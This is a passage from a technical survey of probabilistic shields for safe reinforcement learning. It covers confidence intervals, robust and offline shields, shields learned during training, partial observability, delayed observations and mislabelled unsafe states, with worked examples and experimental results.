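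Clopper–Pearson intervals reduce this number to just under 18,000. They also change the first row, since the upper limit for 10 crashes in 100 attempts is 0.194. A shield then exists with only 100 observations, although it permits little besides the detours.

All these figures are for a model with three unknown numbers. With 100,000 observations for each number, the data contain 30,000 crashes, so they would normally have to come from a simulator or extensive records of past accidents. Brorholt and colleagues instead collect data while the agent is already acting.

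A designer who cannot build a shield from 100 observations will naturally collect more and try again, which can invalidate the guarantee. A 95 per cent interval is reliable when the number of observations is chosen in advance, but not when the designer keeps checking and stops as soon as the result looks good. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show that, for some transition probabilities, common intervals recomputed after every observation are certain to miss the true value at some point if sampling continues indefinitely. They found this mistake in the correctness proofs of several published algorithms. However, they could not find a case where implementations with Hoeffding intervals reliably failed, because these intervals are so wide.

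One solution is to plan the attempts in advance and divide the error probability among them too. If the designer plans to try all four sample sizes in the table, each attempt gets a quarter of the 0.05. With 100,000 observations, the worst-case risk of one shortcut rises to just under 0.2, so the shield still allows it. Another solution is to use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously for every number of observations. Kueffner and colleagues used them to build algorithms that needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

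### Transitions that never appear in the data

So far, the designer has known which transitions are possible and has estimated only their probabilities. Without this knowledge, no finite amount of data can rule out an unseen transition. Suppose a robot has waited in its parking bay for a million steps without an accident. If waiting is safe, its minimal risk is 0. If a truck hits the bay with a probability of one in a billion per step, a robot that waits forever will eventually be hit with probability 1. Both cases would almost certainly produce the same data, so the designer cannot tell from the data which risk is correct.

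There are two common ways around this. In the first, the designer supplies the graph of the MDP, which lists the possible next states for each action. This is realistic when people understand what can go wrong but not how often, as with a sensor that sometimes fails. The list has to be complete, because the shield assigns probability 0 to any transition not on it.

In the second, the designer assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. With enough observations, the designer can then rule out unseen outcomes. Once the lower limits on the probabilities of the outcomes seen so far add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other outcome would have a probability below p_min.

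Suppose an action has led to the same state every time, and p_min is 0.01. With τ = 0.05/3, the lower Clopper–Pearson limit exceeds 0.99 after 477 observations. For p_min = 0.001, the limit must exceed 0.999, which takes almost 4,800 observations. If the graph is unknown, the number also depends on the size of the model, because any pair of states could have a transition between them. A model with 1,000 states and four actions has four million possible transitions, and dividing the error probability among them raises the number of observations from 477 to about 1,900.

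Neither assumption comes from the data. A minimum probability may be easy to justify in a game or a machine with known failure rates, but it is much harder to justify in open traffic. If p_min is too high, the designer may declare the graph complete before a rare accident has appeared.

### Risk budgets for the worst case

*Robust Shielding* adapts the risk budget to robust MDPs. The agent assigns a budget b′(s′) to each next state as before, but the shield now checks these budgets against the worst distribution in the set:

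max_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σ_s′ μ(s′) · b′(s′) ≤ b,

b′(s′) ≥ V_rob(s′) for every s′.

If the agent chooses its action at random, the first rule applies to the average of these worst cases over the actions. In the shortcut example with 100,000 observations, an agent that takes the first shortcut can reserve at most 0.106 for s1, compared with 0.111 if the probabilities were known. The detour alone needs 0.105, so the agent may take the second shortcut only 1.4 per cent of the time, instead of 12.3 per cent. If the true crash probabilities are 0.1, its actual risk is 0.191.

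Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits has a risk of at most p, whatever the adversary chooses. The adversary may base its choices on the history, so the proof also covers an environment whose probabilities change during a run, provided they stay within their intervals. If the set contains the true MDP, the limit holds there too, both during training and afterwards. With a total error probability of 0.05, the set contains the true MDP with probability at least 0.95. The shield requires an upper bound on V_rob that is at most p in the initial state and that a further round of value iteration does not raise. Otherwise, as with 100 observations in the table above, no shield exists.

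A second theorem concerns the reward. If V_rob is exact, the shield accepts every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the set. It may still reject a policy that is safe in the true MDP, because the data do not yet prove that it is. The loss this causes depends on three quantities:

- η is the largest distance between the true distribution of an action and any other distribution in its set. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.
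- c is the margin by which the worst-case minimal risk at the start stays below p.
- H is the highest expected number of steps until the run either breaks the safety rule or can no longer break it.

If the total return always lies between −B and B, the best policy under the shield loses at most

2B · ηH / (c + ηH)

compared with the best safe policy. In the example with 100,000 observations, η is 0.0049, c is 0.095 and H is 3. If each attempted shortcut earns one point, B is 2, and the formula gives a maximum loss of about 0.53. The actual loss is only about 0.1, since an agent that always takes the first shortcut can attempt 1.01 shortcuts on average instead of 1.11.

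This version of the theorem assumes that V_rob is exact, c is positive, the environment has finitely many states, and every distribution in the set allows the same transitions. If the shield uses a safety-relevant model, the history in that model must also determine whatever the model leaves out. An error in computing V_rob adds a further term. Another version of the theorem covers discounted returns. Both versions show that the shield loses less as the data improve, but they rarely provide a useful number for large models. The theorem's only general value for H grows exponentially with the number of states.

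Hamel-De le Court and colleagues know of only one earlier shield for robust MDPs, which they consider sound but overly conservative. That shield, by Robert Reed and Morteza Lahijanian (2025), gradually adds allowed actions to each state of an interval MDP.

### Tests of the robust shield

The experiments in *Robust Shielding* used two versions each of three tasks:

| Task | States in the shield's model | Risk limit p |
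|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, limited number of fast downloads | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, random danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb, avoid all bombs | 225 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb, reach a medic in time after a bomb | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| PAC-MAN | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| PAC-MAN with slippery movement | 4,624 | 0.5 |

In the second streaming task, a danger level rises and falls at random and must not exceed 20. The fast download raises it with probability 0.8 and the slow one with probability 0.4. In the medic task, an agent that hits a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more step.

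A simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and the intervals had an overall confidence of 95 per cent. The agents then learned with PPO under one of four shields. The first used the exact probabilities, and the second used point estimates. The other two were robust shields, one with a known graph and one with a graph learned using a known p_min.

Agents under the point-estimate shield often earned high rewards, but they frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. Agents under the robust shields met the requirement at every sample size for which such a shield existed. With few samples, they were far safer than necessary and earned less reward. As the number of samples increased, their reward came close to that of agents whose shield used the exact probabilities.

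In slippery PAC-MAN, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet even a limit of 0.5. The version without a known graph also needed a minimum number of samples in every task before one could be sure that the samples included all the transitions.

The evaluation was small, with each safety figure based on 45 episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. This is enough to detect a shield that fails often. But in the medic task, where the risk limit is 0.01, a shield with twice the permitted risk would have a 40 per cent chance of completing all 45 episodes without a violation. Four of the six tasks allow a risk of 0.5, so the experiments provide little evidence that the shield meets strict limits, and that claim rests on the proof.

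### Shields from a fixed data set

The robust shield was tested with a simulator that can produce as many samples as needed. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must learn entirely from records of what an earlier policy did, and these records may hardly cover some states. Galesloot and colleagues build a shield for this setting in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

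One method requires the designer to supply the MDP's graph and the sets of unsafe and target states. It then constructs an interval MDP, using Hoeffding intervals for the estimated transition probabilities, and computes the worst-case risk of each action. This risk includes the possibility of never reaching the target. The shield allows an action if its worst-case risk is below an absolute threshold θ.

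Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 minus the total error probability, every allowed action has a true risk of at most θ if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. This guarantees that a safe continuation exists, but the agent may not follow it. As with any threshold shield, the total risk can exceed θ. They deliberately ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

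More data can therefore make the agent less safe. With θ = 0.2 and 10,000 observations of each probability in the shortcut example, both shortcuts have a worst-case risk of 0.218, so the shield blocks them and the agent crashes with probability 0.1. With 100,000 observations, the worst-case risk falls to 0.199, so the shield allows both, and an agent that takes both crashes with probability 0.271. The theorem holds in both cases. A robust risk budget of 0.2 would have prevented the second result.

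Two details of the implementation weaken the guarantee. First, the intervals are centred on estimates that a prior pulls towards equal probabilities, rather than on the observed frequencies. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover intervals shifted in this way. The shift becomes small relative to the interval width as data accumulate, so its practical effect is probably minor.

Second, the theorem does not cover states where no action meets the threshold and the shield has to use its fallback. With little data, there must be many such states. The PAC-MAN task has a threshold of 0.01 and a total error probability of 0.1. Even if all of that 0.1 were assigned to a single transition, its upper Hoeffding limit could not fall below 0.01 with fewer than about 15,000 observations. The shield therefore probably relied on the fallback in most states next to a ghost.

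### Improving an existing policy safely

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with safe policy improvement, which looks for a policy that performs at least about as well as the baseline, the policy that produced the data. The method SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) keeps the baseline's probability for any action that appears too rarely in the data for a given state. It gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those with enough data. This protects against errors in estimates based on few data, but it also preserves any dangerous behavior of the baseline that the data do not cover well.

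The shielded version first removes the blocked actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones. Suppose the baseline goes left with probability 0.4, right with 0.2, back with 0.1 and forward with 0.3, and the shield blocks going forward. The shielded baseline then goes left with probability 0.5, right with 0.3 and back with 0.2. If the data contain too few examples of going back, the new policy keeps that probability at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to whichever of left and right has the higher estimated return. The new policy is meant to improve on the shielded baseline, so it could earn less than the original baseline.

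Galesloot and colleagues also shielded DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of an action when the estimate is uncertain. They tested both methods, with and without a shield, on four benchmarks:

- randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, some of which are traps;
- "Wet Chicken", where a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall (26 states);
- "Frozen Lake", a slippery grid with holes (64 states);
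- a PAC-MAN maze with two ghosts (117,649 states).

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times with new data and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst ten (1 per cent). With small data sets, the shielded methods generally did better on both measures, and the gain was usually larger in the worst runs. With large data sets, the shielded and unshielded methods performed similarly. The difference was greatest in PAC-MAN, where the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs had a higher return than the average unshielded run at every data set size.

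Galesloot and colleagues judged safety from the returns and did not report how often accidents occurred. In all four benchmarks, only unsafe states bring negative rewards, so a negative average return shows that the policy has accidents, but a positive one does not rule them out. With a shield, the average return stayed above zero in three benchmarks. In the random MDPs, it started slightly below zero, probably because many actions there carry some risk of ending in a trap. In Frozen Lake with little data, neither the shielded nor the unshielded agents reached the goal, but the shielded agents avoided the holes while the unshielded agents took unsafe actions.

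In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline performed worse as the data set grew. The threshold stayed the same while the intervals narrowed, so the shield allowed more of the baseline's risky actions. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen thresholds that work well for small data sets, and they found it difficult to choose a threshold that also works well for large data sets.

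## Can a shield be learned while the agent is already acting?

The robust shields of the previous section need data from a simulator or old records before the agent starts. If neither is available, the agent has to collect the data itself, and its shield has to improve as the data comes in. A cautious shield blocks every action whose risk is still uncertain, so the agent never gathers the data that would show which of these actions are safe. If a more lenient shield allows them, the agent has accidents while learning which ones are dangerous.

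Suppose a shield allows risks of up to 0.05 and uses Hoeffding intervals that each miss the true value with probability 0.0001. An action that crashes in 1 per cent of attempts needs about 3,100 attempts before a cautious shield can accept it, but the shield permits no attempts until then. A lenient shield keeps an action that crashes in 20 per cent of attempts available for about 220 attempts, about 44 of which end in a crash.

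### One loop for the model, the shield and the policy

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent learn the model, the shield and the policy together. They assume that the designer knows the graph of the MDP but not its probabilities, and that these probabilities do not change over time. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a table of counts, one for each possible transition, all set to zero.
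2. Before the first episode and again after every 1,000 episodes, it estimates the transition probabilities from the counts. The model checker PRISM then computes a new shield from the estimate.
3. In each step, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest estimated return with probability 0.95. With probability 0.05, it picks an action at random from all available actions, including those the shield blocks.
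4. After each step, the algorithm updates the counts and the agent's Q-learning estimates.

The shield is the memoryless threshold shield with a fallback, described in an earlier section. It uses θ = 0.05, κ = 0.01 and a lookahead of 100 steps.

The third step includes random actions because a cautious shield treats actions the agent has hardly tried the same way as actions known from the data to be dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent explored using only actions the shield allowed. The agent generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This kept it from discovering better routes in two of their five tasks, but made no significant difference in some of the others.

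The shield does not check these random actions, so they also rule out any strict guarantee during training. The agent takes five of them on average in an episode of 100 steps, and even a perfect shield could not prevent the accidents they cause.

The first shield also offers little protection, because it has no data. Under the worst possible probabilities, any action that can lead to an accident looks almost certain to do so. If all available actions look equally dangerous, the fallback allows them all.

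Random exploration also fills the gaps in the data slowly. With four actions in a state, the agent tries a particular blocked action in only about one of every 80 visits. Collecting the 3,100 attempts from the calculation above would take about 250,000 visits to that state.

### From counts to a shield

Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways to turn the counts into probabilities. The first produces point estimates. It adds nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome to the real ones, so an untried action that can either succeed or crash starts with an estimated crash probability of 0.5. The second produces PAC intervals, using Hoeffding's inequality as in the previous section, with a total error probability of 0.1.

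The third method, linearly updating intervals (LUI), starts with an initial interval and gives it the weight of ten observations. If this interval runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, then after n attempts with k crashes, the new interval runs from about

k/(n + 10) to (k + 10)/(n + 10).

The method counts the ten imaginary attempts as successes for the lower limit and as crashes for the upper limit. If new data fall outside the current interval, it gives the old limits the weight of only five observations, so the limits move further towards the data.

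The following table compares the three methods for an action that crashes in exactly a tenth of attempts. Each PAC interval has an error probability of 0.0001 and is centred on the observed frequency.

| Attempts | Point estimate | PAC interval | LUI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.161 | 0 to 0.323 | 0.091 to 0.182 |
| 1,000 | 0.107 | 0.030 to 0.170 | 0.099 to 0.109 |
| 10,000 | 0.101 | 0.078 to 0.122 | 0.0999 to 0.1009 |

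LUI needs far less data than PAC intervals to become precise, and Brorholt and colleagues use it as their default, but only the PAC intervals have a guarantee for finite data. The width of a LUI interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough data the interval is narrower than the likely error. If the true crash probability is 0.1, an interval computed from 10,000 attempts in a single update contains that value only about one time in seven. All three methods approach the true probabilities if the agent makes every possible transition infinitely often.

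The shield also needs a rule for choosing a value from each interval. A pessimistic (or robust) shield assumes the worst probabilities in the intervals, and an optimistic shield assumes the best. If the risk of an action lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.2, the pessimistic shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. Before the first update, the optimistic shields in the experiments classified almost every action as safe. Optimism encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions until there is enough data to classify them as unsafe, but the agent has accidents while collecting that data.

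### Results in five tasks

Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and repeated each 100 times. They used the tasks from the lookahead experiment ("crossroads", "gravity" and an aircraft avoiding another plane) and two others. In "antlion", an ant has to walk around a predator and may slip towards it. In "sinkholes", the agent can choose among several goals and has to avoid holes. The default shield used LUI and the pessimistic reading. The table compares its final policies with those of an unshielded agent that received a penalty for every accident.

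| Task | Unshielded: reward | Unshielded: unsafe runs | Adaptive shield: reward | Adaptive shield: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | 9.57 | 40.1% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 30.35 | 99.2% | 8.27 | about 4% |
| Aircraft | 14.36 | 7.3% | 14.89 | 8.3% |

In "crossroads" and "gravity", the unshielded agent accepted the penalty because the dangerous route brought more reward. The adaptive shield prevented this, but in "gravity" its agent earned less than half as much reward as an agent whose shield used the exact probabilities, and was only about as safe. The agent with the exact probabilities earned 19.86, with 4.5 per cent unsafe runs.

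In the aircraft task, the adaptive shield made the final policy slightly less safe than having no shield at all. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to uneven data. The agent soon finds a high-reward but imperfect route and uses it often, so the intervals along it become narrow. Suppose this route's true risk is 0.08 and the shield estimates it at between 0.07 and 0.09. A safer route with a true risk of 0.03 may still have an interval from 0 to 0.4, because the agent has rarely tried it. A pessimistic shield compares the upper bounds, 0.09 and 0.4, and keeps the agent on the familiar route. An optimistic shield compares the lower bounds, 0.07 and 0, and allows the safer route.

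The aircraft task is especially prone to this error because the other plane changes altitude at random, so the agent needs more data to learn how it behaves. In that task, the shield mostly relied on its fallback. In the other tasks, one or two updates were usually enough for the shield to find actions below the threshold, except for the pessimistic shield with PAC intervals, whose intervals sometimes stayed too wide.

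The choice of estimator also affected where the agent went. In one run of "antlion" with 10,000 episodes, the agents with pessimistic LUI and PAC shields reached the goal along a few narrow paths. The agent whose shield used point estimates hardly left the area around the start, probably because the nine imaginary observations of each outcome made unfamiliar actions look dangerous.

How often the shield should change depends on the task:

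| Episodes between updates | Aircraft: unsafe runs | Antlion: reward | Sinkholes: reward | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | −10.74 | 78.71 | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | −10.46 | 84.78 | 2.95 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 5.27 | 57.05 | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 6.06 | 57.93 | 12.92 | 8.2% |

In "gravity", updating the shield frequently made the agent safe but unsuccessful. In the aircraft task, frequent updates made the agent less safe, perhaps because the shield committed it to a route before it had seen many others. In "crossroads", the interval between updates made no difference. In "antlion", "sinkholes" and "gravity", the reward dropped after the first update and recovered as the policy adapted to the new shield.

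Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, or directing the random actions towards states and actions with few data. They have not yet tested either idea.

### Adapting to an environment that changes

The algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues weights old and new observations equally, which makes sense only if the probabilities stay the same. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) presents shields for traffic lights, where an accident or construction site can change the flow of cars at any time. The designer again knows which transitions are possible, but the number of states can be infinite because a queue has no maximum length.

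The method estimates probabilities from counts of past outcomes, giving older observations less weight. After each observation, it multiplies the old counts for that state and action by a factor λ below 1 and adds 1 to the count of the outcome that occurred. In one example, an action has 162 possible outcomes, each with an initial count of 1. With λ = 0.9, a single observation raises the estimated probability of the observed outcome from 0.006 to 0.013. The initial counts soon stop mattering much, and the total count approaches 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. The estimate then depends mostly on the last ten or so observations, so it adapts quickly when the probabilities change but stays imprecise even when they don't.

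To keep the model finite, the method sets a limit for each queue and treats all longer queues as equal to the limit. Whenever it observes a longer queue, it raises the limit at the next update. In one simulation, the limit for the busiest road rose from 3 cars to 14.

Pranger and colleagues' shield minimises the long-run average of two penalties, one for unequal traffic queues and one for overruling the controller. It does not limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The shield is optimal for the current estimated model, but they do not bound its error in the real environment. In a simulation of part of Helsinki, they blocked a section of highway and shielded six crossings. The original controller let traffic build up on the detours, while the shields adapted and reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude.

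### Learning an automaton from observations

Two other methods start without a graph and learn one from the agent's runs. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) assume only that someone has decided which observations matter for safety. In their grid worlds, these are the type of ground and whether any of the four neighbouring cells contains a pit, but not the agent's exact position.

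The learning algorithm arranges the observed runs in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges two points if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what happened after them. The result is an MDP whose probabilities are the observed frequencies. Merging lets the shield generalise. For example, if the agent has slipped into a pit from one icy cell, the shield can also protect it in similar cells it has never visited.

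After every 1,000 episodes, the method of Tappler and colleagues learns a new MDP from all the runs so far and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if its probability of staying safe over the next two steps is at least 95 per cent of the safest action's. During training, the shield treats actions that do not yet appear in the learned MDP as changing nothing, so the agent can explore. For permanent use afterwards, they propose a shield that treats every such action as a certain violation.

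The learned MDP approaches the true one only as the amount of data tends to infinity, and Tappler and colleagues state that they cannot enforce absolute safety. The agent has to fall into some pits before the shield can detect them. Early in training, the shielded agents in one group of grids fell into a pit almost every time, like the unshielded ones.

The tests covered 24 slippery grid worlds, in three shapes and eight sizes, with 30 repetitions each:

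- In the "zigzag" grids, where the direct route passes close to pits, the shield made no difference in the three smallest grids but helped in the others. In the two largest, the unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes.
- In the largest "walls" grid, the shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes. The unshielded agents had not managed this after 30,000.
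- In the "slippery shortcuts" grids, the shield had almost no effect, because the agents found safe paths without help.

In the "walls" grids, the shield helped when the learned MDP had fewer states than the grid had cells. Otherwise, learning the model was no easier than learning the task.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn a model without probabilities and compute a classical shield from it. They treat the environment as a second player whose moves the shield can observe. In the water tank, for example, these moves are the amounts of water flowing in and out. The method assumes that both players' moves together fully determine what happens next.

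Waga and colleagues' method merges similar points in the observed runs. The standard algorithm merges two points unless the data contradict the merge. With little data, this would often make a safe action look unsafe, and the shield would block exploration. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if the agent has observed the same sufficiently long sequence of moves and results after both. Their shield treats untried actions as safe.

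They prove that the shield is safe if the learned automaton correctly reproduces every possible run of the real system. They argue that this condition eventually holds for the part of the system the agent can reach under the shield, if the agent keeps trying all available actions and the episodes are long enough. But the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, so it does not guarantee safety at the start of training.

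In a car-racing simulation, the shield reduced the number of training episodes in which the car spun off the road by about 77 per cent. In a grid with a second robot that moved at random, the reduction was much smaller, from 6,996 unsafe episodes to 5,623. The final controllers in the grid were safe in 73 per cent of test runs, compared with 80 per cent without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the merged model had also blocked useful exploration. In the taxi task, the shield raised the share of safe test runs from 57 to 100 per cent. Learning the automaton lengthened training by up to two and a half hours.

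### Images and continuous motion

If the agent sees its environment through a camera, even listing the safety-relevant observations may be hard. A latent model is a neural network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and predicts how these numbers will change. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli, uses such a model to simulate possible futures and estimate how likely the agent is to stay safe. Estimates like this are unreliable if the learned model is inaccurate. The two researchers later wrote that shields of this kind have some theory behind them but often lack strict guarantees.

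Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. As Brorholt and colleagues describe the method, it learns a shield with the autoencoder, then adjusts the safety threshold in a later phase of reinforcement learning. Such a shield needs neither a graph nor transition probabilities, but it can detect a danger only if safe and dangerous situations still differ after compression.

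Simulation also takes a lot of computation when the acceptable risk is small. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 simulated runs without an accident, and the shield would have to repeat this for every decision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids simulation by using a model that calculates its own uncertainty.

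A Gaussian process predicts the next state of a moving system from its current state and action, with a normal distribution for the error. The distribution is narrow where the agent has collected a lot of data and wide elsewhere. The designer must also provide in advance a simple backup controller and a set of safe states that the system never leaves while this controller is in charge. For a pole balanced on a cart, this set contains states in which the pole is nearly upright.

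Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup controller then acted for a fixed number of steps. For each step, it calculates a region that should contain the true state with high probability. It permits the action if all these regions lie within the safe states and the last one lies within the backup controller's set. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The agent can therefore leave that set as long as the backup controller can return it there with high probability.

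Each check may fail with a small probability, and these probabilities add up over the run. With a failure probability of 0.0001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps stays safe with probability at least 0.9. Unlike an ordinary threshold shield, this method limits the total risk. The theorem assumes that the run starts in the backup controller's set, that the system moves smoothly, and that the predicted distributions are close enough to the true ones. It also assumes that the Gaussian process's error estimates are correct, which requires some data. In the experiments, violations occurred early in training, before the model was accurate enough.

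The method reduces the conflict between exploration and safety by moving much of the exploration into the learned model. The agent improves its policy on short, unshielded simulated runs, where mistakes cause no damage, while the shield checks every action in the real environment. The model still learns only from shielded runs, so it remains uncertain about states that the shield prevents the agent from reaching.

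Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten control tasks with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agents had no violations in any task. In "mountain car", where an underpowered car has to climb a hill without hitting a wall behind it, the shielded agent averaged a return of 91.3. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, the two baselines without a shield, averaged −30.4 and 73.2, with safety probabilities of 0.995 and 0.884. These baselines had neither a backup controller nor a set of states known to be safe. In several tasks, the baselines had higher returns than the shielded agent, but usually by violating the safety requirement. The shielded agents' policies remained unsafe without the shield, so it had to stay in place after training.

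In a test on a hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The backup controller alone kept the robot from falling and earned the full reward of 1,000 for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that more complex machines may need backup controllers that can stabilise them from a wider range of states, and that finding large enough sets of safe states for such machines is still an open problem.

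## What can make a shielded agent unsafe although its shield was computed correctly?

A shield's guarantee applies to its model, which may differ from the real environment. More data improve the model's estimated probabilities but do not correct other kinds of mistakes. The agent may be wrong about its current state, or the designer may have labelled a dangerous state as safe. The environment may change after data collection ends, and the states may leave out something that affects the risk. These problems add to those covered earlier: transitions missing from the model, a lookahead that is too short, and removal of the shield after training.

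### When the agent does not know its state

Almost all the shields described so far look up the current state in a model. Suppose a cleaning robot stands at one of two junctions that look the same to its camera. Turning left leads to a staircase at the first junction, and turning right leads to one at the second. If the shield assumes the more likely junction, the robot will sometimes fall down the stairs, even if every transition probability in the model is exact.

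A partially observable MDP (POMDP) describes such situations. It extends an MDP with a set of observations and, for each state s, the probability O(z|s) of each observation z. The agent receives the observation instead of the state. It can use its past actions and observations to calculate a belief, which gives the probability of each state it might be in.

The shields of Carr and colleagues track only the set of states the agent could be in, not the probabilities in the belief. After the agent takes an action a and observes z, the new set contains every state that it could have reached by taking a from a state in the old set and in which it could observe z. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid all unsafe states with certainty, whichever set results.

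This is a stronger condition than having a safe action in each state. Each junction has a safe turn, but neither turn is safe at both, so the shield has to keep the robot out of this position or give it a way to tell the junctions apart. In the pursuit task "Evade", the agent can see its pursuer only at close range, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked the moves south and east, and the agent scanned to narrow down where the pursuer could be.

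Carr and colleagues prove that an agent under such a shield never reaches an unsafe state. Computing the shield requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities. For safety alone, the model may include transitions that do not exist, as long as it omits none that do. If the agent also has to reach a target, the list of transitions must be exact, because the shield could otherwise rely on a route that does not exist. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action then reaches the target with probability 1, but the theorem does not limit how long this takes.

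In a POMDP, it is easier to guarantee safety with certainty than to bound the probability of an accident. Suppose an action is harmless in one of two possible states and causes a crash in the other. The risk of the action is then the probability of the second state. A shield with a risk limit of 0.02 allows the action if that probability is 0.01 and blocks it if it is 0.5, while a shield that allows no risk blocks it in both cases. The second shield therefore only needs to track which states are possible, whereas the first also needs their probabilities, which are called the belief. A finite POMDP has finitely many sets of possible states but can have infinitely many beliefs. An algorithm can always decide whether some policy is certain to stay safe and reach the target, although this can take exponential time. Finding the policy with the highest expected reward is undecidable in general,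 so no algorithm can solve every case. Bounds on the probability of an accident face the same obstacle because they also depend on the exact belief.

Even so, certainty takes a lot of computation, because a model with 101 states has about 2.5 · 10³⁰ possible sets of states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the computation by dividing the model into regions. It computes a separate shield for each region, including the states just across its border, and the agent may take only the actions that all the regional shields allow. The table shows some of the paper's computation times.

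| Task | States in the full model | One shield | Regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, size 20 | 401 | not finished | 1,605 s |
| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade, size 10 | 16,391 | not finished | 1,609 s |

The time needed to compute a shield depends on how many states the agent can confuse with each other, as well as on the total number of states. In "Obstacle", the agent can observe only whether it is in a trap or at the exit, so it can confuse many more states than in "Evade". Computing the classical shield for an agent that knows its state takes time linear in the size of the model.

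Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu prove that no run permitted by all the regional shields enters an unsafe state. But the theorem does not guarantee that there is always an action that all the shields permit. If the two junctions lay in different regions, one shield would allow only a right turn and the other only a left turn.

### Delayed observations

An agent can also lose track of its state because its observations arrive late. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) models a pedestrian who can move up to one metre in any direction every half second. If a car's observations are 1.5 seconds old, the pedestrian may be three metres from the last observed position. A shield that ignores the delay may let the car keep its speed when it should already be braking.

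The shield is a classical shield for a known maximum delay of k steps. It uses the last observed state and the k actions the agent has chosen since then to compute every state the system could be in now, and it allows an action only if the agent can stay safe in all of them. The algorithm starts with no delay and adds one step at a time. If the agent cannot stay safe from a state with a short delay, it cannot do so with a longer one, so the algorithm removes that state before continuing. In the worst case, computation time still grows exponentially with the delay. For the pedestrian model, the computation took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 9, 34 and 119 seconds with delays of one, two and three steps.

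Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA with a deliberately reckless driving program. The cars had no collisions, but the shields braked earlier and for longer when delays increased. In the pedestrian test, the shield's grid only approximated the car's continuous motion, so the simulation occasionally reached states in which the shield had no safe action left. The proof does not cover these states.

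In a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it, raising the delay from zero to three steps lowered the average score from 42.5 to 26.8 and raised the number of interventions in 2,000 steps from 91 to 122. Overestimating the delay therefore reduces reward, but the guarantee no longer holds if the delay is underestimated.

### Errors in the safety requirement

The designer chooses the set U of unsafe states, and everything the shield computes depends on this choice. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield does not protect against a state that is wrongly marked as harmless in the model. A shield also cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

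The pedestrian model shows that a shield can allow collisions if unsafe states are defined too narrowly. In this model, a state is unsafe if the car is within five metres of the pedestrian, farther from the crosswalk than the pedestrian, and moving faster than 2 metres per second. A car that hits a pedestrian at exactly 2 metres per second therefore never enters an unsafe state. The speed threshold may be a reasonable simplification for a simulation, but on a real road the shield would enforce the wrong requirement.

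If a collision is not labelled as unsafe, more data on how cars and pedestrians move would not reveal the mistake, because the model can predict the collision perfectly and still lack the label. The shield can even make the agent less safe, since blocking every route with a labelled danger may leave only the route whose danger has no label.

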